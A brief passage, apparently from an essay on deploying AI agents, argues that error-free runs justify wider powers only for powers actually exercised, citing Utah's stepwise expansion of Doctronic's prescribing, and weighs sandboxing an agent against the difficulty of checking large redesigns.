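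Error-free runs support giving an agent wider powers only if the agent used those powers in the runs. A thousand successful acne prescriptions would be very weak evidence of how well the system prescribes for another disease. Widening the powers one step at a time, as Utah does with Doctronic's groups of medications, lets a company keep benefiting from the work it has already tested while it collects evidence about the next step.

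The trade-off is less severe when a company can limit an agent's access without limiting its goal. An agent in a sealed container can try to redesign a whole program, and if it fails, the company loses little more than computing time. But a redesign is harder to check than a small repair, so the evidence that it works will be weaker. Most of the risk comes later, when somebody uses the new program.
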